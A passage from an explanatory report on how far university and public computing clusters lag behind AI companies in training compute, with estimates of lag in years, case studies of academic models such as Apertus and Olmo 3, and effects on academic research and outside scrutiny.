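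It is less clear how many machine rooms are full. Princeton's research computing centre has a capacity of 5 megawatts, and Florida's first AI machine used 0.58 megawatts in its benchmark run. A centre the size of Princeton's could hold eight such machines if it were otherwise empty. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 200 times as much power as Princeton's centre. A university campus therefore can't power anything on the scale of the largest company sites, but it may still have enough power for a few hundred more chips.

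AI servers are also hard to house in older buildings because they concentrate a lot of heat in a small space, and many need liquid cooling. New cooling and electrical equipment can take longer to install than the servers. New York's Empire AI has installed both of its machines while waiting for its permanent centre.

Large clusters also need specialists to keep them running. Shu and colleagues cite a projection that North America will be short of 2,500 to 3,000 high-performance computing professionals by 2030. They say junior administrators at leading research universities stay for a median of 18 months, partly because cloud companies and national laboratories pay more. They don't give a source for the 18-month figure.

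According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), the shortage matters for AI in particular because splitting a model across many chips requires expertise in parallel computing, and engineers often have to deal with hardware failures by hand during a long run. Academic work mostly comes from individuals and small teams, who rarely have an engineer with these skills.

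A lack of staff mostly limits what researchers can do with the chips they have, including whether they can run large jobs. It could also slow purchases if a university decides it couldn't operate a larger machine. Neither the survey nor Besiroglu and colleagues give an example of a university that had the money for a cluster but not the staff.

### Shared clusters with many owners

Most large US research universities get part of the money for their main cluster from individual research groups. In a *condo* scheme, a group buys some of the servers and has priority on them, and other researchers can use them when they are idle. Shu and colleagues estimate that about 70 percent of large US research universities have such a scheme.

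At Florida, the group buys a share of the machine instead of particular servers. When the machine has room, the group can use up to nine times its share in additional capacity, but those extra jobs have about one fortieth of the normal priority. A group with shares in four GPUs could therefore use up to 36 more if nobody with higher priority wanted them.

These schemes probably increase a university's total compute, because they bring in grant money that researchers might otherwise have spent on machines under their desks. But the money arrives in small amounts at different times, so a cluster built this way contains several generations of chips on a network that the university chose years earlier. According to Shu and colleagues, most campuses use networks of 100 to 200 gigabits a second, while companies use links of up to 800. Twenty groups that each buy eight GPUs may still be unable to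 train one model efficiently on all 160.

Partners must also agree on when to replace their equipment. Shu and colleagues warn that different accounting schedules can leave one partner with old hardware after the others are ready to upgrade. This problem affects universities that share a machine as well as groups within one university.

University clusters also have to serve chemists, physicists, climate scientists and others besides AI researchers. In surveys that Snell presents, 57 percent of the work on high-performance machines used 64-bit numbers, and in chemistry the figure was 72 percent. Only 32 percent of installed servers had an accelerator such as a GPU. The respondents included companies and governments, but a university chemistry department's needs are unlikely to be very different.

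A university that spends half of its hardware budget on CPUs has half as many AI chips as it could have, but that number can still grow. If the university moves money from CPUs to GPUs, its AI compute will grow faster than performance per dollar for a while. Snell's respondents expected the share of servers with accelerators to rise from 32 to 45 percent in two years. If the total number of servers stayed the same, the number with accelerators would grow by about 19 percent a year.

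### Do universities need more chips?

Universities may have less compute because they want less. Besiroglu and colleagues list limited funding among the reasons for the gap, but they also point out that academic research is more varied than company research and often needs little compute. Companies have good reason to spend heavily on small product improvements, while an academic may learn more from a new question that takes four chips to answer.

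This is a good explanation for much of the difference in how much compute universities and companies have, because a university that bought as many chips as Meta would have little use for most of them. It is less convincing for slow growth on campuses where demand already exceeds supply. Michigan State had to cap use of its cluster, and 300 projects were waiting when Empire AI opened its second machine. Some of this demand exists only because the machines are cheap or free to use, but that was also true before AI models became so large.

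Another reply is that universities don't fully use the chips they have. Shu and colleagues say many clusters have GPUs that sit idle outside busy hours or because of poor scheduling, but they don't say how many. UC San Diego's *Cloud Services* says overhead made buying equipment look cheap, so researchers had an incentive to buy enough for their busiest periods and then used only a fraction of it. The university exempted cloud services from overhead in 2017, partly for this reason.

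The idle chips are therefore probably in small machines that belong to one group. Large shared clusters can be almost full, like Texas A&M's at 95 to 98 percent. But clusters often count a chip as busy when a job has reserved it, even if the job uses only part of its capacity. Shu and colleagues cite an experimental system, MISO, that roughly halved the average time to finish a job by dividing GPUs among several small jobs.

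Idle chips can't account for a gap that widens every year. Even if better scheduling doubled the useful output of every university GPU, the gain would come only once, whereas performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and the total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Idle chips are still a good reason to improve a cluster before expanding it.

### Which causes matter most?

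University clusters probably grow more slowly mainly because university budgets for AI chips rise much more slowly than companies' spending. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the market's compute grows 2.5-fold a year because performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold and spending rises 1.68-fold. Universities can get most of the improvement in performance per dollar too. No other cause on the list has as large an effect every year as the difference in spending growth.

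Empire AI provides some evidence that universities can expand their compute quickly when they have the money, despite other obstacles. When New York's universities and their partners had money for a joint machine, their compute grew roughly eightfold in about a year and a half, even though their permanent building was unfinished and they had to compete for chips and staff. Harvard's Kempner Institute also expanded quickly. These institutions are unusually well funded, however, and a shortage of power or staff might limit a poorer university sooner.

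Of these causes, limited power is the most likely to become more important, because it can slow growth every year once a machine room is full. Small grants, condo schemes and spending on CPUs mainly explain why universities have little compute. The way the survey measured compute probably explains more of the apparent 18 percent growth rate than any of these causes.

Testing this explanation would require yearly records of each campus's spending on AI chips, the chips it bought and retired, and the power it had available. If budgets are the main cause, compute should grow fastest where spending rises fastest, whatever the condition of the building. If power is the main cause, some universities should have money, or even delivered chips, that they can't use. If universities have other priorities, the queues for their clusters should be short.

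The cuts to NSF grants may provide a test sooner. From 2026, universities that depend on federal grants for their hardware should fall behind those with state or private money. If both groups' clusters keep growing at the same rate, federal budgets matter less to campus clusters than universities tend to claim.

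## Who can train a frontier-scale model?

Only a few companies can train a frontier-scale model. Matching the largest known training run would take about 160,000 H100s running for 90 days. The best-equipped university clusters have about 1,000, and the fastest US national machine is equivalent to about 44,000. Universities and public computing centres can still train smaller models, and some of the best open models needed little more compute than a good campus cluster could provide.

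### What one university cluster could train

Harvard's Kempner cluster includes 808 H100s and H200s, which have the same peak speed. *It's All Training* (2026) gives this as 989.4 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits. If all 808 chips worked on one model for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40 percent utilization, the total would be:

808 × 9.894 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10^6 = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Under the cluster's usual limits, a laboratory account using 96 of these chips would get about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in the same time. One user with 16 chips would get about 5 × 10^22.

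For a known model, a second formula gives the compute without any information about the machine:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, a short piece of text. About two of these produce the output, and about four work out how to adjust the parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) uses this formula to compare open models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

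| Run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One Kempner user, 16 chips for 90 days | 5 × 10^22 |
| One Kempner account, 96 chips for 90 days | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 |
| All 808 Kempner chips for 90 days | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2023), usual estimate | 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025), largest known | 5 × 10^26 |

A single Harvard laboratory could therefore train a model of GPT-3's size within its normal limit. Training one of GPT-4's size would take all 808 chips about two years. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site at the time could complete more than 20 such runs a month.

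The assumed 40 percent utilization is realistic for a skilled team while the job is running. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1. No team gets close to 100 percent, because chips don't reach their advertised peak even on simple matrix multiplication. *Democratizing AI* (2025) cites an Nvidia test in which a newer relative of the H100 sustained 82 percent of its advertised peak.

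Over a whole run, 30 percent of peak capacity may be a better guess. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 41 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). But the main phase of training took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and restarts. The model's compute was about 30 percent of what those chips could have done at peak in that time. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also calls 30 percent a reasonable baseline. At that rate, Harvard's total would fall to 1.9 × 10^24.

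Harvard's rules also make such a run unlikely. Under the two-day limit on jobs, a 90-day run would require at least 45 consecutive jobs. If one project reserved all 808 chips, everyone else would share the cluster's 336 slower chips for three months. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner Cluster Governance* (2024) warns that people who monopolize the cluster may have their jobs cancelled or lose access. Sabatini, the institute's co-director, told The Harvard Crimson that months-long projects on large numbers of chips were "definitely absent from Harvard".

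### The largest runs and their cost

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and in September 2026 Epoch still listed this as the largest known training run. Developers have probably done larger training runs since, but they rarely publish enough information for an estimate, and Epoch has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

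The chips at Meta's Prometheus site could perform about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization, nearly five times as much as Grok 4's training needed. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing about fivefold a year, the long-term trend Epoch AI reports, the largest run will use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. That is about twice what Prometheus could do in 90 days, so a developer would need lower precision, a longer run or several sites to stay on the trend. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any developer has stayed on it.

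Ettinger and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour. At that price and 40 percent utilization, a run the size of Grok 4 would cost about $700 million, and the 90-day Harvard run about $3.5 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates, which spread the price of the hardware over its useful life. In those estimates, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

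Training a frontier-scale model would strain even a rich university's budget. The Harvard Crimson cites a report that Harvard's Kempner Institute set aside $150 million for computing over 15 years, including engineers' salaries. That is about a fifth of the estimated cost of one training run the size of Grok 4.

The cost of a training run also excludes most of the upfront spending by the developer or the owner of the data center it rents. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion. A company can spread that over many runs and millions of customers, but someone has to build the site before the first run can start.

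### How many years behind?

The lag is the number of years since the largest training runs were of the size that an institution can manage now. If the largest runs grow at a steady rate, the ratio between the two sizes gives the lag:

lag = ln(largest run ÷ possible run) ÷ ln(yearly growth of the largest runs)

Grok 4 took 200 times as much compute to train as the 808 Harvard chips could provide in 90 days. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the chips were 3.3 years (ln 200 ÷ ln 5) behind the frontier when Grok 4 was released, which matches them to the frontier of about April 2022. By December 2026, 1.4 years after the release, the lag had grown to 4.7 years.

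That date matches the release of a real model, PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022 with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. The formula for known models puts its training compute at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the Harvard run. The match is less exact for a laboratory with 96 chips. Its calculated lag is 6.0 years, but GPT-3, which took about as much compute as the laboratory's run, came out 6.5 years ago.

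The table applies the same calculation to larger machines, assuming that each one works on a single model for 90 days at 40 percent utilization:

| Machine | FLOP in 90 days | Lag in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kempner, one user (16 chips) | 4.9 × 10^22 | 7.1 years |
| Kempner, one account (96 chips) | 3.0 × 10^23 | 6.0 years |
| Kempner (808 chips) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.7 years |
| HiPerGator AI, Florida | 3.6 × 10^24 | 4.5 years |
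| Horizon, US national machine in Texas | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.2 years |
| Alps, Swiss national machine | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 years |
| El Capitan, US nuclear weapons agency | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.2 years |

These results are fairly insensitive to errors because they depend on a logarithm. Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold yearly growth puts the Kempner cluster's lag between 4.4 and 5.2 years. Lowering utilization from 40 to 30 percent adds only about two months.

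For the same reason, the lag is hard to reduce. Doubling the number of chips cuts it by about five months, and cutting it by a full year takes five times as many chips. Training for longer doesn't help much either. If Harvard ran its 808 chips for a year instead of 90 days, it would get four times the compute, equal to 0.87 years of frontier growth, but it would finish nine months later, so the lag would shrink by only about six weeks.

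The lag is in compute only. Data and training methods have improved, so a model trained today with the same 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP as PaLM would be much more capable.

### Why a national machine rarely trains one model

By these figures, a country could train a model larger than GPT-4 if it devoted a whole national machine to the job. El Capitan could in theory train a much larger one, but it exists to maintain nuclear weapons. Hundreds of projects in many sciences share the other national machines, and the operators have to justify every large reservation to the other users.

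Switzerland has come closest to making such a commitment. Its national supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each with the same peak 16-bit speed as an H100. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre used it to train Apertus, a family of open language models. The project used up to 4,096 chips at once, or 38 percent of the machine's total (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

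The second version of Apertus was trained on a smaller share of the Alps supercomputer. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a reservation that grew from about 600 chips to 2,400, or 22 percent of the machine. Using 22 percent instead of the whole machine adds about 11 months to the lag. For roughly two weeks in the middle of the project, another group needed all of Alps, and the Apertus team could train only at night and on weekends.

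A training run can resume after such breaks because the software regularly saves the model's state to disk, but every stop wastes time. The main training of the larger Apertus 1.5 model took 734 hours of running time in 101 segments, averaging about seven hours each. Xu and colleagues calculate that starting jobs, saving and loading the model, and stalling before failures cut the actual rate of progress by about 30 percent.

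*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes other interruptions to the first Apertus project. A storm shut off the lake water that cools Alps, and teams competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award, also needed the machine. The centre could move chips between groups of users, which let it give Apertus extra capacity near a deadline and guarantee the project a minimum when other work took up most of the machine.

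The training project also disrupted other users, because preparing the text put so much load on the shared storage that it was temporarily less available to them. When the team checked websites for permission to use their text, the traffic looked like an attack to internet providers. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated research would also have lost access to outside services.

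### Models from universities, nonprofits and public centres

The table lists the largest recent models from Apertus, Ai2 and Marin, an open project led by Stanford. The Apertus 1.5 figure includes the compute used to train the earlier version, because the team continued training that model.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machine | Grok 4 ÷ model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
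| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | Alps, up to 4,096 GH200s | 74 | 2.8 years |
| Marin 32B | Late 2025 | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Donated Google TPUs | 410 | 4.0 years |
| Olmo 3 32B | Late 2025 | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,024 H100s | 450 | 4.2 years |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | October 2026 | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.6 × 10^24 | Alps, 2,048 GH200s | 66 | 3.9 years |

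The first Apertus came closest to the frontier of its time. Training it took about 6 million chip-hours over roughly 90 days, which would cost about $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released 17 months earlier, had the same number of parameters and was trained on about as many tokens. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3 70B took just under 10^25 FLOP.

Apertus 1.5 was trained to handle images and audio, but the extra training added only about 13 percent to the larger model's compute. The first version had come out thirteen months earlier, so the lag behind the frontier grew by almost that long.

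The Olmo 3 project occupied its cluster for about 56 days, including the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason step by step. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. *UberWeb* puts the training compute for Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba therefore used more compute to train a model with 8 billion parameters than Ai2 used for its 32-billion-parameter flagship.

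A university led Marin, which used about as much compute as Olmo 3, but Google supplied the chips. The project shows that academics can organize a run of this size when a company provides the compute.

Many other public and national projects are much smaller. *EngGPT2* (2026) presents its model as a contribution to "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that a country can build and control itself. Training the model took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and cost about €500,000. One Kempner user at the normal limit could do nearly as much computation in 90 days.

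Other groups start from a company's model. The Southeast Asian project SEA-LION continued training Meta's Llama 70B on another 200 billion tokens. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), this took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly an eightieth of what Apertus needed. This is a sensible way to add languages, but it depends on Meta having already done the initial training, which takes most of the compute.

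### Strong models below the frontier scale

A model can be very good with far less training compute than Grok 4 used. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists its training data as 15.5 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count towards the compute, so the training run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 percent more than the Harvard chips could do in 90 days.

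OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. Harvard's 808 chips could supply that in 108 days. A well-equipped university therefore has enough hardware for the final run of such a model, if it already knows exactly what to run.

How a team trains its model can matter more than a severalfold difference in compute. Apertus 70B used about six times as much compute as Olmo 3, but Ettinger and colleagues found that it solved almost none of the problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Olmo 3.1 Think, which received extensive training in step-by-step reasoning, solved 78 percent. Ai2's previous model of the same size, without that training, solved less than 1 percent. Apertus's developers had other priorities that the test doesn't measure, such as covering more than 1,800 languages.

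### What else a run requires

The final training run often uses only a small part of a project's compute. Apertus 1.5 had an allocation of 9 million chip-hours, and the main training runs used about 2 million of them. The rest covered work such as trial runs, evaluation and later stages of training. At the same ratio, a Harvard project with a 90-day final run would occupy the 808 chips for more than a year.

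Smaller projects have a similar problem. *It's All Training* used about 16,000 chip-hours to create a set of artificial training text, but only about 6,100 of those went to producing the final version. The rest went to exploration and development.

Careful planning can reduce this cost. Ai2 worked out its methods on models with at most 7 billion parameters, then applied them to its 32-billion-parameter model. This worked less well for the later stages, where little theory guides the choice of settings, so the team trained several versions of the model at each stage and compared them. After the first release, it continued the reasoning training for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced the stronger Olmo 3.1.

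A run of this size also needs trillions of tokens of suitable text. The Apertus team filtered out personal information, toxic material and pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, and its final dataset filled 63 terabytes. Ai2 has published a collection of about 9 trillion tokens that the next public project can reuse. Images are harder to collect because many datasets contain only web addresses, so teams have to download the images themselves. While the Apertus 1.5 team was doing this, internet providers blacklisted one of the Swiss centre's shared IP addresses.

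For a university, engineers are probably harder to find than data. The first Apertus report credits about 100 people, including specialists from the supercomputing centre. Coles and colleagues describe months of work on faults in chip drivers, the operating system, the network and storage. Many of these faults had gone unnoticed in smaller jobs.

One bug shows why problems appear at large scale. During a later stage of training, two programs on the same server sometimes picked the same network port, which crashed the job. The chance of this was about 0.6 percent in a small test. On 256 servers, the chance that at least one would fail was:

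1 − (1 − 0.006)^256 = 0.79

A team could test such a program on one server a hundred times, see almost no failures, and then find that most of its large jobs crash.

A finished model also needs chips to answer its users. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes, so a model that generates as many tokens as it was trained on uses a third as much compute as its training did. It usually takes more than a third of the chip time, because chips run less efficiently when generating text. A research group can avoid this by publishing the model for others to run, but a company that depends on subscriptions has to split its chips between serving customers and training its next model.

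### Who can train at the frontier today?

A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably had more than 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI could have finished such a run in about nine days if it had been able to use all of its chips.

Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents and Meta has 2.3 million, which is also enough to train a frontier-scale model, although Epoch AI can't say exactly how much of this goes to their frontier laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon own enough hardware too, but less is known about how much of it they use for their own frontier models.

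OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a developer doesn't need to own a large site. It does need enough money or credit to reserve an entire one for months, and an owner willing to rent it out. No university or nonprofit has resources on that scale. Ai2, one of the best-funded nonprofits, announced $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia for open scientific models (Ai2, 2025). GeekWire reports that the project's first cluster is now running. But if Ai2 spent all $152 million on a single training run at $2 per GPU-hour, it would get about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

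Ai2 built the cluster for shared use and ongoing experiments rather than maximum size. In October 2026 it released new software for training large models that, like Kimi K2, use only some of their parameters for each token. This approach suits an institute that can't compete on scale, because such models get more out of limited compute.

Governments could afford a frontier run, but no US national machine today can complete one in a reasonable time. Using every chip, El Capitan would need about 11 months to match Grok 4's training run, and Horizon would need more than four years. Argonne's planned Solstice machine could do it in less than 90 days if the laboratory gave the whole machine to one model.

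## What does the gap do to AI research?

Companies now build almost all of the leading AI models, but universities still write most of the papers. Academic researchers have moved towards questions they can study with a few chips, often using models that companies trained. The evidence that more compute makes a paper more successful is weak. The clearest harm from the gap is that outsiders can't repeat or fully check the largest experiments.

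### Models and papers

Academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. These figures come from Besiroglu and colleagues, who examined 650 notable models and called a model large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, company teams built 16 on their own and universities built one.

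Companies' share is now higher still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, counts 95 for 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and joint teams made five. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, looking for state-of-the-art results, historical importance or many citations. The list is a good guide to who builds leading models, but it wouldn't include a new training method or a study that found a flaw in someone else's model.

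Universities, however, produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024, while companies produced 11 percent. Companies also had only six of that year's 100 most-cited papers, down from 19 in 2022. The six don't include papers that companies wrote with universities, and Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100. The drop could mean that universities' work has become more influential, or that companies now publish less of their best work.

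The shift began well before language models. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to see what changed after 2012. That year a neural network trained on GPUs won a major image recognition contest, and the method, deep learning, spread quickly. Ahmed and Wahed estimated how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without deep learning, using conferences it had barely affected, such as those on software engineering.

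| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

This comparison is stronger than a before-and-after count because the general growth of computer science affected both kinds of conference. But it measures the effect of deep learning as a whole, which made specialists and large private datasets more valuable as well as compute. The specific evidence about compute comes from the words used in the papers, and Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence only partly to compute. The top universities gained almost as much as the companies, so the main divide in those years was between rich institutions and the rest.

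### What academics study instead

Academics produce a smaller share of research in fields that use more compute. Besiroglu and colleagues counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 25 areas of machine learning. When these words became 10 percent more common in an area, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.7 percent on average, and by 2.8 percent in language modelling. Word counts are a crude measure of compute, and companies may have entered these areas for commercial reasons.

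Academics still study large models, but they rarely train them from scratch. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks. Such papers grew from 2 percent of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. Academics led about three quarters of the foundation model papers.

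Nearly half of the papers studied inference, which means running a finished model, and another 36 percent studied ways to adapt one. Only 13 percent studied initial training, and no other group used significantly more GPUs than the rest. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Researchers most often used models from Meta's Llama family, which anyone can download.

Researchers' hardware has still improved a lot. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted GPU details from papers at the three main language-processing conferences. The median paper's reported hardware rose from 91 teraFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, or 69 percent a year. The 2025 figure equals the peak speed of four A100s.

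That is much faster than the 18 percent a year that Shu and colleagues gave for university machines, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Some of the papers are by company researchers, and the share that reported both the type and number of GPUs rose from about 15 to 49 percent, so part of the increase may come from a change in which papers report their hardware. Even so, researchers fell further behind the leading company machines, which grew 2.7-fold a year, or about 140-fold over five years, while the median paper's hardware grew 14-fold.

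Some researchers worry that the field is becoming less varied. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies that found a "narrowing of AI research" while company research expanded. This overlap doesn't show that unequal compute caused the narrowing. A popular model that is free to download could also draw many groups to the same questions. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

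### Does more compute make a paper more successful?

Papers that use more GPUs get somewhat more citations. It is unclear whether the GPUs are the cause, because a strong research group may attract money for GPUs and would also write good papers without them.

Chen and colleagues tried to account for some of these differences. Of their initial 13,921 papers, 38.5 percent gave enough detail to calculate hardware speed. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the fastest hardware had 84 to 90 percent of the reported computing capability but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. If hardware and citations were unrelated, that fifth would have had about 20 percent of the citations.

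Papers in the best-equipped fifth were also more likely to be among the most-cited tenth (14.5 percent, compared with 9.1 percent of the others). But the others still made up about 70 percent of the highly cited papers, because there were four times as many of them.

The team then compared papers of the same year, conference and topic, adjusting for the number of authors and organizations. Using ten times as much hardware was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher (95 percent interval 1.3 to 5.8). In a slightly smaller sample, accounting for the authors' and institutions' earlier records reduced the estimate from 3.1 points to 2.7. A different citation ranking gave an estimate of only 1.3 points, and the true value could be zero.

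These results suggest that compute has little effect on how well a published paper does, but they don't measure its effect on research as a whole. Experiments that groups couldn't afford never became papers, so they are missing from the data. The hardware measure is also rough, because it counts a one-hour test and a three-month training run on the same chips as equal. Errors like this usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, but differences between groups that Chen and colleagues couldn't observe may make it look stronger.

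Hao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 613 rejected or withdrawn ones at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes both. Accepted papers used more GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar. Hao and colleagues conclude that access to more GPUs makes publication in a top venue more likely, but this comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong.

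Their data also show that published GPU figures are unreliable. For 140 papers, they could compare the text with what the first author told them. In 46 percent of cases, the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments the paper left out.

A convincing test would give compute to randomly chosen applicants, or compare groups that narrowly won an allocation with groups that narrowly missed one. Neither study does this, so the size of the causal effect is unknown.

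### Researchers leaving for companies

Many AI researchers have left universities or never taken a job at one. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publications to US Census Bureau employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Industry here means any employer outside higher education, so it can include some government and nonprofit jobs.

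Pay is an obvious reason to leave academia for industry. Adjusted for inflation, top 1 percent earnings in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while those in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Large companies offer both the highest pay and the most compute, so these data can't show how many people would have stayed if universities had had more chips.

After moving permanently to industry, researchers wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year on average and obtained about six times as many patents. They may have been just as productive, but other researchers can read and build on less of their work.

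In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tested whether publishing leads companies to hire researchers. They followed about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors with similar referees' scores, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years.

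This is good evidence that companies recruit researchers because of their published work. Five years after joining one of these companies, researchers published 46 percent fewer AI papers than similar people who had taken tenure-track jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year because of these moves, plus almost 2,000 in other areas of computer science. They call the estimate rough, partly because people may publish unusually often just before changing jobs. The loss may also be smaller than it looks from the number of papers, because the researchers' output of highly cited AI papers rose after they moved.

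Studies disagree about how the quality of research changes when it moves into companies. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki et al., 2025) found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. The study used data on 143,000 researchers, according to the review *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive* (2026). But *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a 2024 study in which papers by company teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited.

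Both findings could be true. Company teams may do better than the average university team because companies hire strong researchers, even if those researchers did more original work before they moved. Companies also tend to hire people after a run of success, when some decline is likely wherever they work.

The share of new AI PhDs going to companies has recently fallen. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, and that all of the growth went to academia. The report describes industry's share as flat, but Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* gives its figures as 77 percent in 2022 and 63 percent in 2024. With 22 percent more graduates, those shares mean the number going to industry was flat. Companies' compute grew very quickly in those two years, so a widening gap doesn't always draw a larger share of new researchers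 out of universities.

Some researchers work for both a university and a company, so they can use large computers and still teach. Professors interviewed for *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (Fortune, 2025) disagreed about whether such arrangements have become less common.

### Can outsiders check the largest models?

Scientists normally check an important result by repeating the experiment, but few can afford to repeat a large training run. Ai2's Olmo 3 took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would take a researcher with four A100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed about 70 years. Olmo 3 is unusually easy to study because Ai2 publishes far more about its models than most developers do.

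Most developers don't release enough for anyone to try. The AI Index found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and only four had fully open code. In 2020, about half of models had open training code. Fudan University notes in a commentary on the AI Index that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

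Outsiders can still find many faults in a finished model by testing it, if the company has released it. But they can't change the training data and train the model again to see whether a fault disappears. They also can't tell whether a new model is better because of a new method or because the company used more compute.

The compute gap and company secrecy both limit outside scrutiny, and more university compute would address only the gap. It would let academics repeat experiments whose developers publish the code and data, but it wouldn't make companies publish them. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods from competitors, although publishing can help them recruit researchers and build a reputation.

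### Open models, paid access and outside evaluators

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Researchers can examine its internal calculations, adapt it with new data and keep using the same version for years. For many questions, using such a model is a good substitute for training one, and it saves almost all of the cost. The wide use of BERT and Llama suggests that researchers agree.

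Large open models still need a lot of hardware. Kimi K2's trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes at least 13 H100s. That is more than three times as many GPUs as the median foundation-model paper used. Storing the parameters at 4 bits would cut the number to seven, but the outputs might be less accurate.

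Researchers also can't learn from open weights how a model would have turned out with different training. Companies decide which models to release, and Besiroglu and colleagues warn that these choices can steer academic research towards topics that interest the companies. A university that relies on downloaded models depends less on its own chips and more on companies' release decisions.

With paid access, a researcher sends questions to a model on the company's machines and gets answers back. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 this way, making it the most common type of release that year. A small group can test a leading model without owning AI chips, but the group usually can't see the model's parameters or internal calculations. If the company withdraws the model, nobody else can repeat the study exactly.

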